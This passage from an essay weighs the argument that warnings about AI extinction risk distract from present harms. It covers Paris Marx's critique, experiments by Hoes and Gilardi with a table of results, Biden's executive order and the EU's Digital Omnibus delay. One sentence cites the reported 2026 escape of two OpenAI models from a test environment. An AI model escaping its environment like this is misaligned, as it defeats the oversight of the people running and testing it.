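Other critics made the distraction argument earlier and more directly. In May 2023, the technology critic Paris Marx wrote in the newsletter Disconnect that the attention paid to Hinton "continues to distract us from the real conversations we should be having". Marx wanted to discuss employers' power over workers, the use of AI against marginalised communities and its environmental harm. In his column on Hinton that month, Kampmark criticised Hinton's motives rather than his choice of subject.

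Marx was unfair to Hinton in one respect, since Hinton had also warned the *New York Times* about fake images and lost jobs. Marx's case also depends on a technical judgement that Kampmark avoided, that it was a "fantasy" to think AI was about to surpass human intelligence and would then manipulate people. If that is right, time spent on the danger is wasted. But the events of 2026 described above, including the reported escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment, make it harder to treat loss of control as purely imaginary.

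The distraction argument makes one claim about public concern and another about lawmakers' priorities. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. The first, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans.

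In each experiment, one group read five headlines and short introductions about existential risk. Other groups read about immediate harms or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

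The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected their views of immediate harms. The adjusted p-value accounts for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, and by convention a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
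|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to have less impact, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been due to chance. But the two experiments differed. Half the participants in the second were British, and each person rated one statement of each kind, whereas those in the third rated them all. The article's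 title is therefore a little too firm. Hoes put it better in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

Participants were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. In the third experiment, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely to happen. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found a compatible result in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where they tested messages on 1,063 people. Concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, while campaigns centred on existential risk had not mobilised the public for long.

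This doesn't settle whether lawmakers are distracted. Survey participants can give every danger the top score, but legislatures have limited time and summits have limited seats. Officials also take advice from experts and companies, so their priorities can shift even if public opinion doesn't. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper answering critics who wanted existential risk set aside, notes that the subject had come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the summit. But to show distraction, a critic would need evidence that governments then spent less time or money on present harms than they otherwise would have.

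Martin fears that exaggerating the existential threat from AI could repeat a mistake governments made a decade or two ago. They warned in good faith of a "Cyber 9/11" and put effort into a threat that turned out to be close to non-existent, while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that allowed data theft and intimidation on a huge scale. This is a good example of how an exaggerated threat can draw attention away from real harms, but the effort was wasted because the threat was not real. Whether effort spent on existential risk from AI is wasted depends on how likely the danger is, and pointing to present harms cannot settle that.

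Biden's executive order, issued a few days before the summit, gives the distraction argument some support because it set more exact rules for at least one of the graver risks than for present harms. The order covered civil rights, privacy and workers' welfare as well as national security, but Frank observes that it was specific on only a few issues, including biological weapons. Developers of models trained mainly on biological data had to report to the government at a lower level of computing power than other developers.

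The European Union's record in 2026 is also mixed, because lawmakers acted quickly on one present harm but delayed protection against several others. The EU's AI Act places duties on those who make or use "high-risk" systems, including software for screening job applicants and assessing borrowers, two of the harms in the letter to Sunak. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, with effect from 2 December 2026. The delay came after three years of public warnings about extinction, but the timing alone does not show that the warnings caused it.
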